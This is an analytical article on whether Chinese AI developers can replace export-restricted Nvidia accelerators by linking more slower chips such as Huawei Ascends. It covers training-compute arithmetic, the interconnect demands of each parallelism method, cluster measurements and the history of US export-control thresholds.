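# Linking many slower chips to replace export-restricted AI accelerators, and how limits on interconnect affect it

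## The workaround and the arithmetic behind it

Training a large AI model takes more arithmetic than any single chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China. A Chinese developer who cannot buy them can instead train on a larger number of slower accelerators linked together. This substitution, fan-out for short, needs more chips, more electricity and more interconnect, which is the set of links that carry data between accelerators. Interconnect speed is measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

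### Why large runs already use thousands of chips

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. During training, an accelerator multiplies a batch of text, encoded as numbers, by those weights to predict each next word. It compares the predictions with the real text, works back through the model's layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so engineers rate an accelerator by how many of these operations it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, peaks at 989 trillion (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

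No chip runs at its peak for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of a cluster's peak rate that goes into the model's own computation, and 40% is ordinary for a large run on Nvidia hardware. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations, which the biggest recent models exceed, would take a single H100 about 800 years and ten thousand of them about a month. In its 2026 study of Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend accelerators, the AI research institute Epoch AI estimates that frontier models require tens of thousands of chips. Linking many slower chips therefore extends what every large developer already does, and the dispute is about how far it can be extended.

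Two networks of very different speeds connect the chips in a cluster. A scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins a limited group of accelerators closely enough to share the work of one layer of the model. A scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins those groups into the full cluster. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) transcribes a May 2025 session in which Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang showed reporters the hardware for both networks on a server. Switches connect the accelerators inside the machine, and adapters of 800 gigabits per second connect it to other machines. Each adapter carries 100 GB/s in each direction, or 200 GB/s in total. NVLink gives Nvidia's B200, the 2024 successor to the H100, a total of 1,800 GB/s, about nine times as much.

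Data moves faster still inside the chip's own package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the logic that does the arithmetic and connected to it by thousands of fine wires. The B200 reads its HBM at 8,000 GB/s, while the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, reads its HBM at 3,200 GB/s. A computation has thousands of gigabytes per second available within one package, but only hundreds at best when it has to cross to a neighbouring chip.

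### Why Chinese developers have slower chips

US controls cover both finished chips and the means of making them. Because the rules limit performance, Nvidia designed weaker models for the Chinese market, including the H20. Even that supply has been unreliable. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences, and by November 2026 the company assumed no data-centre chip sales to China in its sales outlook, as *Nvidia chair dismisses idea of rehiring Huang and vows fast search* (2026) reported.

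The alternative is a domestic chip, for which the controls on manufacturing matter more. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and come almost exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, uses older machines. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin generation. Blablová and Rahman also cite reported yields, the share of chips that work, of below 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC on comparable 7-nanometre processes.

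Poor yield leads to slower chips. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a foundry with many defects has reason to make smaller dies. Huawei's 910C had two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them because of SMIC's yields. As a result, Huawei's 2026 flagship has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

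### How many slow chips replace one fast one

US rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format. Analysts often divide a chip's TPP by that figure to express its speed in "H100-equivalents".

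What a developer gets out of a cluster follows from one equation:

**useful training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

If two clusters run for the same time at the same utilisation, the number of slow chips needed to replace a fast one is the fast chip's peak speed divided by the slow chip's. The H20 peaks at about 148 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 2,370. By this measure, one H100 equals about 6.7 H20s, and one B200 equals about three Ascend 910Cs.

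| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Chips needed to match one H100 | Chips needed to match one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Replacing one B200 with three 910Cs looks manageable on paper. The three chips match its arithmetic throughput and together have 384 GB of memory to its 192 GB, with a combined memory bandwidth of 9,600 GB/s to its 8,000 GB/s. Compute, memory and memory bandwidth all add up as chips are added, but splitting the same work across more packages means more data has to move between them.

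Price was less of an obstacle in 2022, when a dollar bought about as much arithmetic from Huawei as from Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman put Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B at around $16,000 for 376 teraFLOP/s, and Nvidia's H100 at $44,000 on release for 989 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, the variant with more and faster memory, though it had to assume a price of $20,000 for the Huawei chip.

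These ratios are less stable than they appear in the table, because they change with each Nvidia generation and with the number format. A B300 already has 6.75 times the peak 4-bit speed of an Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. A developer who links enough chips to match one Nvidia generation will need still more to match the next. TPP also does not account for a chip's lack of shorter number formats. A B200 can work with 4-bit numbers at about four times its 16-bit speed, while the shortest format an H100 supports is 8-bit, at twice its 16-bit speed. For a run that can use 4-bit numbers throughout, replacing a B200 therefore takes about 4.5 H100s rather than 2.3.

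### The claim and its weak term

The best-known argument for linking many slower chips comes from Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive. In a front-page interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 10 June 2025, he conceded that Huawei's single chips were a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei uses "cluster computing to compensate for single chips", as translated in Schneider (2025), *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. He later said that with "stacking and clustering" the company's computing results match the state of the art. Schneider notes that the two remarks are hard to reconcile, and that Huawei and Beijing both have reason to play down Chinese chips while Washington debates its controls.

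Huang has made a similar argument, most bluntly in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 15 April 2026. "AI is a parallel computing problem, isn't it?" he asked, and since China has energy to spare, "they just gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". When Patel objected that the 910C has between a third and a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang answered, "They use twice as many." He was Nvidia's chief executive at the time. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia announced his reinstatement less than two weeks later. The argument also supports his case for permission to sell in China, because controls achieve little if Chinese developers can simply add chips.

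His numbers are reasonably accurate for peak arithmetic speed. He called 7-nanometre chips "essentially Hopper", the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and the 910C reaches about three quarters of an H100's peak. Two 910Cs have a higher combined peak than an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. They fall short of a B200, and two Ascend 950s only just match an H100.

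ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, a reply from the following week, argues that chips in a large cluster must keep stopping to exchange data, so each added chip contributes less and eventually nothing. In *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*, Liu reports doubts within the Chinese industry about the complexity and cost of very large linked systems. Epoch AI expects a shortage of HBM to limit how many chips Huawei can make.

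ChinaTalk overstates what its example shows. It compares two hypothetical countries, each with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. One has about 1.55 million chips and the other about 7 million, and ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train the next generation of frontier models. But the second country's best chips are also scattered over several sites, and most of its stock is older hardware and chips meant for running finished models. A fairer test of linking many slower chips would put them in one place, on a good network.

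In the equation, supply and the cost of buying and powering chips limit the number of chips a developer can use, while poor links reduce utilisation, which the simple ratios hold constant. Suppose the cluster of fast chips runs at 40% utilisation and the cluster of slow ones at 25%. These figures are illustrative, and the second is not a measurement of any Chinese system. The number of slow chips needed would then rise by a further factor of 40/25, or 1.6. Replacing one H100 would take 10.7 H20s, and replacing one B200 would take 4.8 Ascend 910Cs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 107,000 H20s to replace, up from 67,000. A developer with only 67,000 could still run the same job, but it would take 144 days instead of 90.

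Utilisation also falls within a single chip. Blablová and Rahman cite benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which an H100 reaches only 700 to 750 of its theoretical 989 teraFLOP/s, even on a plain matrix multiplication. For the 910C, they rely on tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found about 60% of the H100's performance. They apply that percentage to the H100's theoretical peak and get 593 teraFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. If DeepSeek compared it with the H100's measured performance, the figure would be nearer 420 to 450 teraFLOP/s, and the 910C would be losing over 40% of its peak before any network losses. Software adds to the loss. Developers often describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming tools, as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes.

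Network delays grow with the cluster, unlike a software fault, which engineers can fix once for small and large clusters alike. Communication takes up more of each step as chips are added, so utilisation depends on the number of chips. Adding chips increases useful compute only while the number of chips multiplied by utilisation keeps rising. If a developer doubles the number of chips and utilisation falls from 40% to 30%, useful compute rises by half. If utilisation falls to 20%, the extra chips use electricity without adding useful compute.

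## How training is split across chips and what the links must carry

Chips in a training run wait for one another because each needs results from others. How long they wait depends on how the developer divides the work. Data parallelism divides the text, tensor parallelism divides each layer, pipeline parallelism divides the stack of layers, and expert parallelism divides sets of weights that are each used for only some of the text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, argue that this list is complete for today's models. A single matrix multiplication can be split only along the data or the weights, so any further division has to put different multiplications on different chips.

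Large runs combine the methods. Slides by the Nvidia researcher Deepak Narayanan describe training the company's Nemotron-4 340B model on 6,144 H100s, with each layer split 8 ways, the stack of layers 12 ways and the text 64 ways. Each chip sustained about 405 teraFLOP/s, or 41% of its peak. The worked example here uses the same layout, with the speed rounded to 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, to train a model shaped like OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Width is how many numbers represent each token (a word or part of a word) as it passes from layer to layer. Each batch in the example contains 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 12.6 million tokens.

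### Data parallelism

Data parallelism puts a copy of the model, called a replica, on each chip or group of chips and gives each replica its own share of the batch. The replicas compute different corrections to the weights, called gradients, and must add them together so that all copies stay identical. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens once per batch.

In a ring all-reduce, each of N chips starts with S bytes and cuts them into N pieces. Every chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds each chip holds the finished total for one piece, and another N − 1 rounds carry the totals to everyone. Each round moves S/N bytes per chip. With a one-way bandwidth B and a fixed delay a per round, the operation takes

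**time = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B + 2(N − 1) × a**

The volume each chip sends barely depends on group size. It is 1.75 times S in a group of 8 and almost exactly 2 times S in a group of 1,000. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove that chips cannot do it with less, although switches that perform the additions can roughly halve the traffic. The delay grows in proportion to N in a plain ring, but real software does better. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a simulator for running finished models, fits measurements of Nvidia's communication library NCCL with the same bandwidth term and a startup term that grows only weakly with group size. Other patterns need fewer rounds than a ring. In recursive doubling, for example, chips swap data with partners at distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and finish in about log₂N rounds. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*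 (2025) found NCCL 1.5 to 2 times slower than a rival library that probably uses this pattern, for messages of half a megabyte to a megabyte sent between servers.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If d replicas share a batch of b tokens and exchange 16-bit gradients, the ratio of communication time to computation time is 2(d − 1)P/(3bB), where P is the sustained speed of one chip and B is its network bandwidth in each direction. In the worked example, with one 400-gigabit network card per chip (50 GB/s each way), the ratio is 0.027. With data parallelism, communication therefore takes little time compared with computation as long as the batch is large.

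The batch cannot grow indefinitely, though. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a critical size the extra accuracy hardly helps. In the approximation Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a batch at the critical size achieves half of the best possible improvement per step, and one four times larger achieves 80%. The developer then processes four times as much text per step for 1.6 times the progress. How fast the critical size grows with total compute is unsettled. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root, while DeepSeek has reported something close to the cube root.

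Replicas also need memory, so a common variant stores only a slice of the weights on each chip and fetches the rest just before use. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) put this variant's traffic at 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism when a chip processes its share of the batch in one go. If the chip splits its share into several pieces, it normally has to fetch the weights again for each piece.

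### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices of each layer into t slices, one per chip. All t chips process the same tokens, but each gets only a partial result, so an all-reduce must combine the results before the next step can begin. The usual scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 96 layers therefore needs 384 for every portion of text it processes, while data parallelism needs one for the whole batch.

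A layer of width h has about 12h² weights, and each requires a multiplication and an addition per token. For n tokens, the forward pass through the layer costs 24nh² operations, which t chips complete in 24nh²/(tP) seconds. Each all-reduce sums n × h numbers of two bytes, so the two together take 8nh(t − 1)/(tB) seconds, leaving out the delay. Dividing the second time by the first gives

**communication / computation = (t − 1)P/(3hB)**

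The number of tokens cancels out, so a larger batch does not change the ratio. Only wider layers, faster links, fewer slices or slower chips reduce it.

For 8 chips at 400 teraFLOP/s and a width of 12,288, the ratio of communication time to computing time depends on the link's bandwidth. Spheron (2026), a cloud provider, lists the H100's NVLink at 900 GB/s in total, or 450 GB/s each way. Nvidia cut this to 200 GB/s each way in the H800, the version it made for China. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass but has the same number of exchanges, so the ratio over a whole training step is two thirds of the ratio for the forward pass alone.

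| Link | One-way bandwidth | Ratio in the forward pass | Share of the whole step spent waiting, if nothing overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 GB/s | 0.17 | 10% |
| H800 NVLink | 200 GB/s | 0.38 | 20% |
| One 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 1.5 | 50% |

These figures are on the low side because the sustained 400 teraFLOP/s is an average over the whole run, including time spent waiting. An H100 reaches 700 teraFLOP/s or more while multiplying matrices, and at 700 the NVLink ratio would be 0.30.

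Overlapping communication with computation can reduce this delay. A step then takes as long as the slower of the two instead of their sum, so when the ratio of communication time to computation time is below 1, communication could in principle add no time. At a ratio of 1.5, at least a third of the communication time still adds to the step. Tensor parallelism makes overlap difficult because the all-reduce needs the output of one multiplication and the next multiplication needs the result of the all-reduce. Engineers can split the multiplication into smaller ones and send each result as it finishes, but Fan and colleagues note that small multiplications use the chip less efficiently. Transfers of gradients and stored weights are easier to overlap with computation. A chip can send gradients for one layer while it works on the next, and can request weights in advance because they do not depend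 on the computation in progress.

Layer width also limits t, because each slice must be large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy while the chip reads weights from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs square matrices at least 896 wide. By the same calculation, a chip with a quarter of the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth needs a width of only 224, so a developer using such chips can cut the layers into more slices before memory bandwidth limits each chip's speed.

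### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each group sends its output, called activations, to the next group. If each chip in a tensor group sends only its own share, the forward-pass ratio is pP/(12hLB) for p stages and L layers. In the worked example, each stage has 8 layers and the ratio is 0.007 at 50 GB/s. Pipeline parallelism therefore tolerates slow links better than any other method.

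Its cost is idle time. Later stages have nothing to do until the first data arrive, and early stages run out of work before the last data leave. Developers cut each replica's share of the batch into m microbatches and feed them in one after another, which leaves each stage idle for

**(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)**

of the time. In the example, each of the 64 replicas has 48 sequences, so with one sequence per microbatch and 12 stages the idle share is 11/59, or 19%. Interleaving reduces it. Each group takes several short runs of layers from different parts of the model in place of one long run, so that work reaches it sooner. With i runs per group, m in the formula becomes i × m, and traffic between stages rises by about the same factor i. With eight single-layer runs per group, the idle share falls to about 3%. Other schedules fill the gaps by postponing the calculation of weight gradients. These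 can remove the idle time completely if there are at least 2p − 1 microbatches, at roughly twice the memory of interleaving.

The formula assumes that all stages take equally long, which is hard to arrange. Fan and colleagues profiled a shortened version of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model on 256 GPUs with four pipeline stages. The formula gives 4.5% idle time for their schedule, but the last stage had 20% more computing than average, and the first stage spent 29% of each step on pipeline transfers and waiting for other stages. A pipeline with more stages has fewer layers in each, so a single slow layer unbalances it more.

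### Expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so each layer requires two exchanges, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results. These exchanges are called all-to-alls because every chip may send data to every other chip.

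A token that uses k experts goes to at most k chips, however many chips there are. Fan and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of tokens per chip, tensor-parallel traffic grows with t − 1, while expert traffic never exceeds k times the chip's own tokens. Expert groups can therefore be much larger than tensor groups.

They still need fast links because the experts are narrow. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert has an inner width of 2,048. An expert with three matrices performs 6 × 7,168 × 2,048 operations on a token of width 7,168, and sending the token there and back in 16-bit numbers moves 4 × 7,168 bytes. For the experts' part of the layer, the ratio of communication time to computing time is therefore 2P/(3 × 2,048 × B), where P is the chip's sustained speed and B is the link bandwidth. For a chip sustaining 400 teraFLOP/s, the ratio is 0.29 at 450 GB/s and 2.6 at 50 GB/s. Fan and colleagues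 keep each expert group inside one NVLink network, using 64 of its 72 GPUs. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s with custom software that reduced much of this traffic and overlapped it with computation.

The number of experts limits how many chips a developer can spread them across, and uneven demand can slow the run before the developer reaches that limit. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it finishes late and the other chips in the group wait.

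### Replacing fast chips with slow ones

Suppose a developer replaces each group of 8 fast chips with 32 chips at a quarter of the speed and cuts each layer into 32 slices. The group's total arithmetic speed stays the same, but (t − 1)P in the tensor formula rises from 7 × 400 to 31 × 100, an increase of 11%. To keep the ratio at 0.17, each slow chip needs about 500 GB/s each way, slightly more than the 450 GB/s that each fast chip had. The group's total bandwidth therefore has to rise from 3,600 to about 16,000 GB/s, a factor of 4.4.

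This is because every chip in a tensor group has to receive results for all of the group's tokens, however small its share of the layer. Quartering the arithmetic per chip therefore leaves the traffic per chip nearly the same. If the developer instead buys links in proportion to chip speed, at 112.5 GB/s each, total bandwidth stays the same and the forward ratio rises to 0.75. If communication doesn't overlap with computation, waiting then takes up a third of each step instead of a tenth, and the 32 chips do about a quarter less useful work than the 8 they replaced.

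The same calculation applies when three Ascend 910Cs replace one Nvidia B200. In a group of eight B200s, each chip has 900 GB/s of bandwidth each way. The 24 910Cs that match the group's peak arithmetic would each need about 985 GB/s to keep the same ratio, if they sustained the same share of their peak.

However, a developer who uses four times as many chips does not have to add the extra ones to the tensor groups. The table shows what each slow chip needs to keep the original ratio, depending on where the extra chips go.

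| Where the extra chips go | One-way bandwidth per fast chip | Needed per slow chip | Change in total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor groups, from 8 to 32 chips | 450 GB/s | 498 GB/s | 4.4× |
| Replicas, from 64 to 256, same batch | 50 GB/s | 51 GB/s | 4.0× |
| Replicas, from 64 to 256, batch four times larger | 50 GB/s | 13 GB/s | 1.0× |
| Pipeline stages, from 12 to 48 | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 4.0× |
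| Expert groups, from 64 to 256 chips | 450 GB/s | 113 GB/s | 1.0× |

For data parallelism, the fourfold rule holds if the batch stays the same, because each replica still has to receive the complete gradient. It no longer holds if the batch can grow with the number of replicas, because each slow chip then has four times as long to compute between exchanges. That requires a batch still below the critical size. For pipeline parallelism, the rule holds in theory but hardly matters because there is so much slack: with links a quarter as fast, the ratio would rise from under 1% to under 3%. The rule doesn't apply to expert parallelism, since a token visits the same number of experts however widely they are spread. But the expert group needs a fast network with four times as many connections, each a quarter as fast.

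Slow chips therefore put the least load on the links when tensor groups stay at 8 and the extra chips form more replicas. Each chip in a tensor group then needs only 113 GB/s, a quarter of the original figure. The gradient exchange runs over the slower outer network, but even if each chip's share of that network falls to 12.5 GB/s, the exchange takes only 11% as long as the computation. Some of the exchange can also run during the backward pass.

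Adding replicas or stages increases pipeline idle time. With the batch fixed, going from 64 replicas to 256 cuts the microbatches per replica from 48 to 12, and the simple schedule then leaves chips idle 48% of the time, up from 19%. Using 48 stages with 48 microbatches leaves them idle 49% of the time. Interleaving reduces idle time to about 10% with 256 replicas, but only to near 33% with 48 stages, because each stage has just two layers to interleave. However, each slow chip in the 256-replica layout has to hold as large a part of the model as a fast chip did, which requires high-bandwidth memory that Chinese manufacturers lack.

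Dividing the extra chips between larger tensor groups and more replicas reduces the traffic further. Fan and colleagues model a layer in which the chips store slices of the weights and fetch the rest, and derive the tensor group size that minimises communication time:

**t = √(1.2 × (w/s) × (B₁/B₂))**

Here w is the inner width of the layer, s is the number of tokens per chip, B₁ is the bandwidth inside the tensor group, and B₂ is the bandwidth among the chips that share slices of the weights. With w = 49,152, s = 8,192, B₁ = 450 GB/s and B₂ = 50 GB/s, the best tensor group size is 8. If four times as many chips process the same text, s falls to 2,048 and the best size rises to 16. Both kinds of traffic per chip then fall by about half, so four times as many chips need about twice the total bandwidth. This estimate ignores delays and overlap, and groups of 16 need a fast network that reaches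 all 16 chips.

Delay grows with group size in any case. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an all-reduce over NVLink among 8 chips has a delay of about 10 microseconds. In a plain ring of 32 chips with the same delay per step, it would be about 44 microseconds. In the worked example, the data transfer in an all-reduce of one 4,096-token sequence takes about 390 microseconds, so the delay would rise from about 3% of the transfer time to 11%.

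### Measurements on large clusters

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trains on H800s. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, report that its production runs spend 30% to 50% of their time on communication. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) gives a similar range for five production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, from up to 20% of the time per batch for one model to up to 55% for another. ByteDance's range and the figures for four of the five other jobs exceed the table's 20% for an H800 tensor group, as expected, since they also include traffic between servers.

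These shares are upper bounds on the time lost, because some communication may overlap with computation. *The Life of a Token* (2026) also distinguishes the volume of data sent from the part that delays a step. The link that carries the most data may not cause the most delay. *NIXT* (2026), which presents a tool for logging traffic, recorded Nemotron-4 340B on 2,048 GPUs and found that 70% of the bytes in collective operations crossed network cards, while 30% stayed on NVLink. A developer who looked only at volume would spend money on the outer network. But *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite pattern for lost time at Meta, where data-parallel exchanges are large but often overlap well with computation, while tensor-parallel exchanges often have no overlap, even on the fastest links.

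Using more chips also means longer distances between them. Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs extends over several buildings. Si and colleagues report that the delay between two GPUs is 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings. The chips could also send 2.8 times as much data between zones and between buildings as those links can carry. Meta rewrote its communication software to cope with these limits and shortened each training step of its Llama 4 models by up to 12%.

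At ByteDance, He and colleagues found that spreading an exchange over more of the cluster's blocks of servers, each served by its own switches, cut bandwidth by up to 17% for collective operations and by up to 70% for the direct transfers that pipelines use. In a test on 96 GPUs, keeping pipeline neighbours close together raised speed by about 2%. On a production run with more than 9,600 GPUs, a scheduler that placed groups of GPUs according to the network's layout gained 10.6%. This gain was possible because more than 99% of GPU pairs never exchange data directly.

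The best recent results come from much better links. Fan and colleagues trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on up to 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The links carried 900 GB/s each way within groups of 72 GPUs and 100 GB/s between groups. When the batch size grew with the cluster, tripling the number of GPUs from 4,096 to 12,288 reduced the speed per GPU by less than 2%. With a fixed batch size, doubling the number of GPUs from 6,144 to 12,288 multiplied throughput by 1.84, an efficiency of 92%.

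The fixed-batch test is closer to what a developer with slow chips faces, but in one respect it is harsher. Each GPU had half as much text to process at unchanged speed, so it had less computing time in which to hide communication. When many slow chips replace fewer fast ones, each chip has less to compute but computes more slowly, so the time available for exchanges stays the same. The test does not show how training would perform over links slower than the GB300's.

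The same work also shows that scaling depends on software. When the shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro model ran on the same hardware, speed per GPU fell by 21% between 256 and 1,024 GPUs with an alternative Nvidia implementation, compared with 2% with the new method. At 512 GPUs, the alternative implementation's visible waiting time for weights varied between 390 and 932 milliseconds from one step to the next, almost entirely because GPUs had to wait for the last one in their group to start the exchange. Larger groups make such waits more likely because any member can be late, and faster links do not remove them.

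### How large a run the links allow

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run could become before data movement seriously reduced utilisation. They simulated servers of eight H100s each, joined by InfiniBand. At about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, more than a hundred times the largest run at the time, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

Training reaches a harder limit near 2 × 10³¹ operations, because layers and batches must be processed in sequence. If one multiplication and its exchange take 9 microseconds, and a forward and backward pass through a model of 100 blocks requires 400 of these in sequence, each batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At most about 2.2 billion batches then fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, this limits the text available for training, and a model sized to match that amount of text needs about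 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding chips cannot raise this limit, whereas a shortage of bandwidth only makes each added chip less useful.

Slower chips can raise or lower the number of operations at which utilisation starts to fall, depending on the speed of their links and memory. In the paper's bandwidth formula, this threshold rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth, and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. A server with a quarter of the arithmetic speed but the same links and memory could have a threshold 256 times higher, at which point delay would become the constraint. If its links and memory were also four times slower, the threshold would drop by a factor of 16, to about 10²⁷ operations. The simulations show the same effect between two Nvidia generations. The older A100 reaches 3 × 10²⁸ operations before utilisation starts to fall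 and the H100 reaches 2 × 10²⁸, because arithmetic speed roughly tripled while network bandwidth only doubled.

A developer with weak chips is far from reaching even the lower threshold. A three-month run of 10²⁷ operations would need more than a million chips, each running at a quarter of the H100's sustained speed. The cluster that Fan and colleagues used, which is among the fastest with published figures, would complete about 10²⁶ operations in three months.

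The 2024 estimate depends heavily on its batch size, since both limits rise with the square of the batch. Fan and colleagues ran their largest test with about 100 million tokens per batch, 25 times the 4 million in the estimate. If batches of that size train a model as efficiently as smaller ones, both limits rise about 600-fold. Their test measured speed, so it doesn't show whether they do. But the estimate is optimistic in assuming that chips never fail and that the delay between any two servers is the same. The ultimate limit falls with the square of the delay, so a tenfold longer delay on the exchanges within each layer would reduce it a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10²⁹. This gives developers a strong reason to keep tensor groups within a rack and let only the once-per-batch gradient exchange cross between buildings.

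## What US export controls say about links between chips

US export rules currently set no general limit on the speed of links between AI chips. They had one from October 2022 until 17 November 2023. Since then, regulators have limited the speed and density of individual chips and the machines that Chinese organisations may build with American parts. Since November 2026, they have also limited the total computing power that data centres abroad may rent to Chinese companies. Most of these changes were aimed at ways around earlier rules.

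### Linked computers in earlier rules

American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they licensed supercomputers by the speed of each machine. In 1994, engineers at a NASA centre built Beowulf, a parallel computer made of 16 ordinary PC processors joined by Ethernet. Anyone could copy the method with parts that needed no licence. In 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, called the controls ineffective because they could not stop other countries from clustering slower machines.

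Entry 4A003.g of the US control list covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. That threshold is low, since a single 400-gigabit network card carries 50 GB/s. But the entry excludes passive cables, connections inside a machine and the controllers that attach a computer to a network, so it covers little of a modern cluster.

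Equipment covered by 4A003.g needs a licence for China when a company sells it separately. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, added a note that lets exporters use a licence exception called GBS to ship such equipment as part of a computer system (BIS, 2023), but GBS is not available for China.

Entry 4A003 also measures computers by their aggregate performance across many chips. The newer entry for AI chips, 3A090, measures each chip separately, so the number of chips a customer buys makes no difference under that entry.

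### October 2022: a limit on speed and links together

BIS created entry 3A090 in October 2022. It covered a chip only if the chip's speed reached 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and its connections to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions and excluding connections to memory. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip before the H100, just met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink.

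The control applied only to chips that met both criteria, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same speed on AI arithmetic but with NVLink cut to 400 GB/s, from 600 GB/s on the A100 and 900 GB/s on the H100. The connection between each chip and its server also counted towards the limit, adding about 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800, for totals of about 464 and 528 GB/s.

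Buyers lost little performance to the H800's slower links. In the worked example of a GPT-3-shaped model, a tensor group of eight H800s does about 11% less useful work than one of eight H100s if communication and computing do not overlap. The loss can be larger for mixture-of-experts models. For DeepSeek-V3's experts, the ratio of communication time to computing time rises from 0.29 on H100s to 0.65 on H800s.

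The 2022 test also did not limit how many chips could be linked together. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 and very fast links needed no licence, however many a customer bought, and three or four together would match an H100.

### October 2023: a limit on performance density

BIS dropped the link test a year later. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together equal a restricted one. It therefore introduced a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, roughly those of the 16-nanometre generation and later.

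In the document that announced the change, BIS states in one reply to public comments that it retains the transfer-rate test, but the thresholds adopted in the same document include no such test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also reports that BIS adopted density "as opposed to interconnect speed".

For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the 2023 thresholds work as follows.

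| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Outside | Outside | Notice | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Outside | Notice | Notice | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

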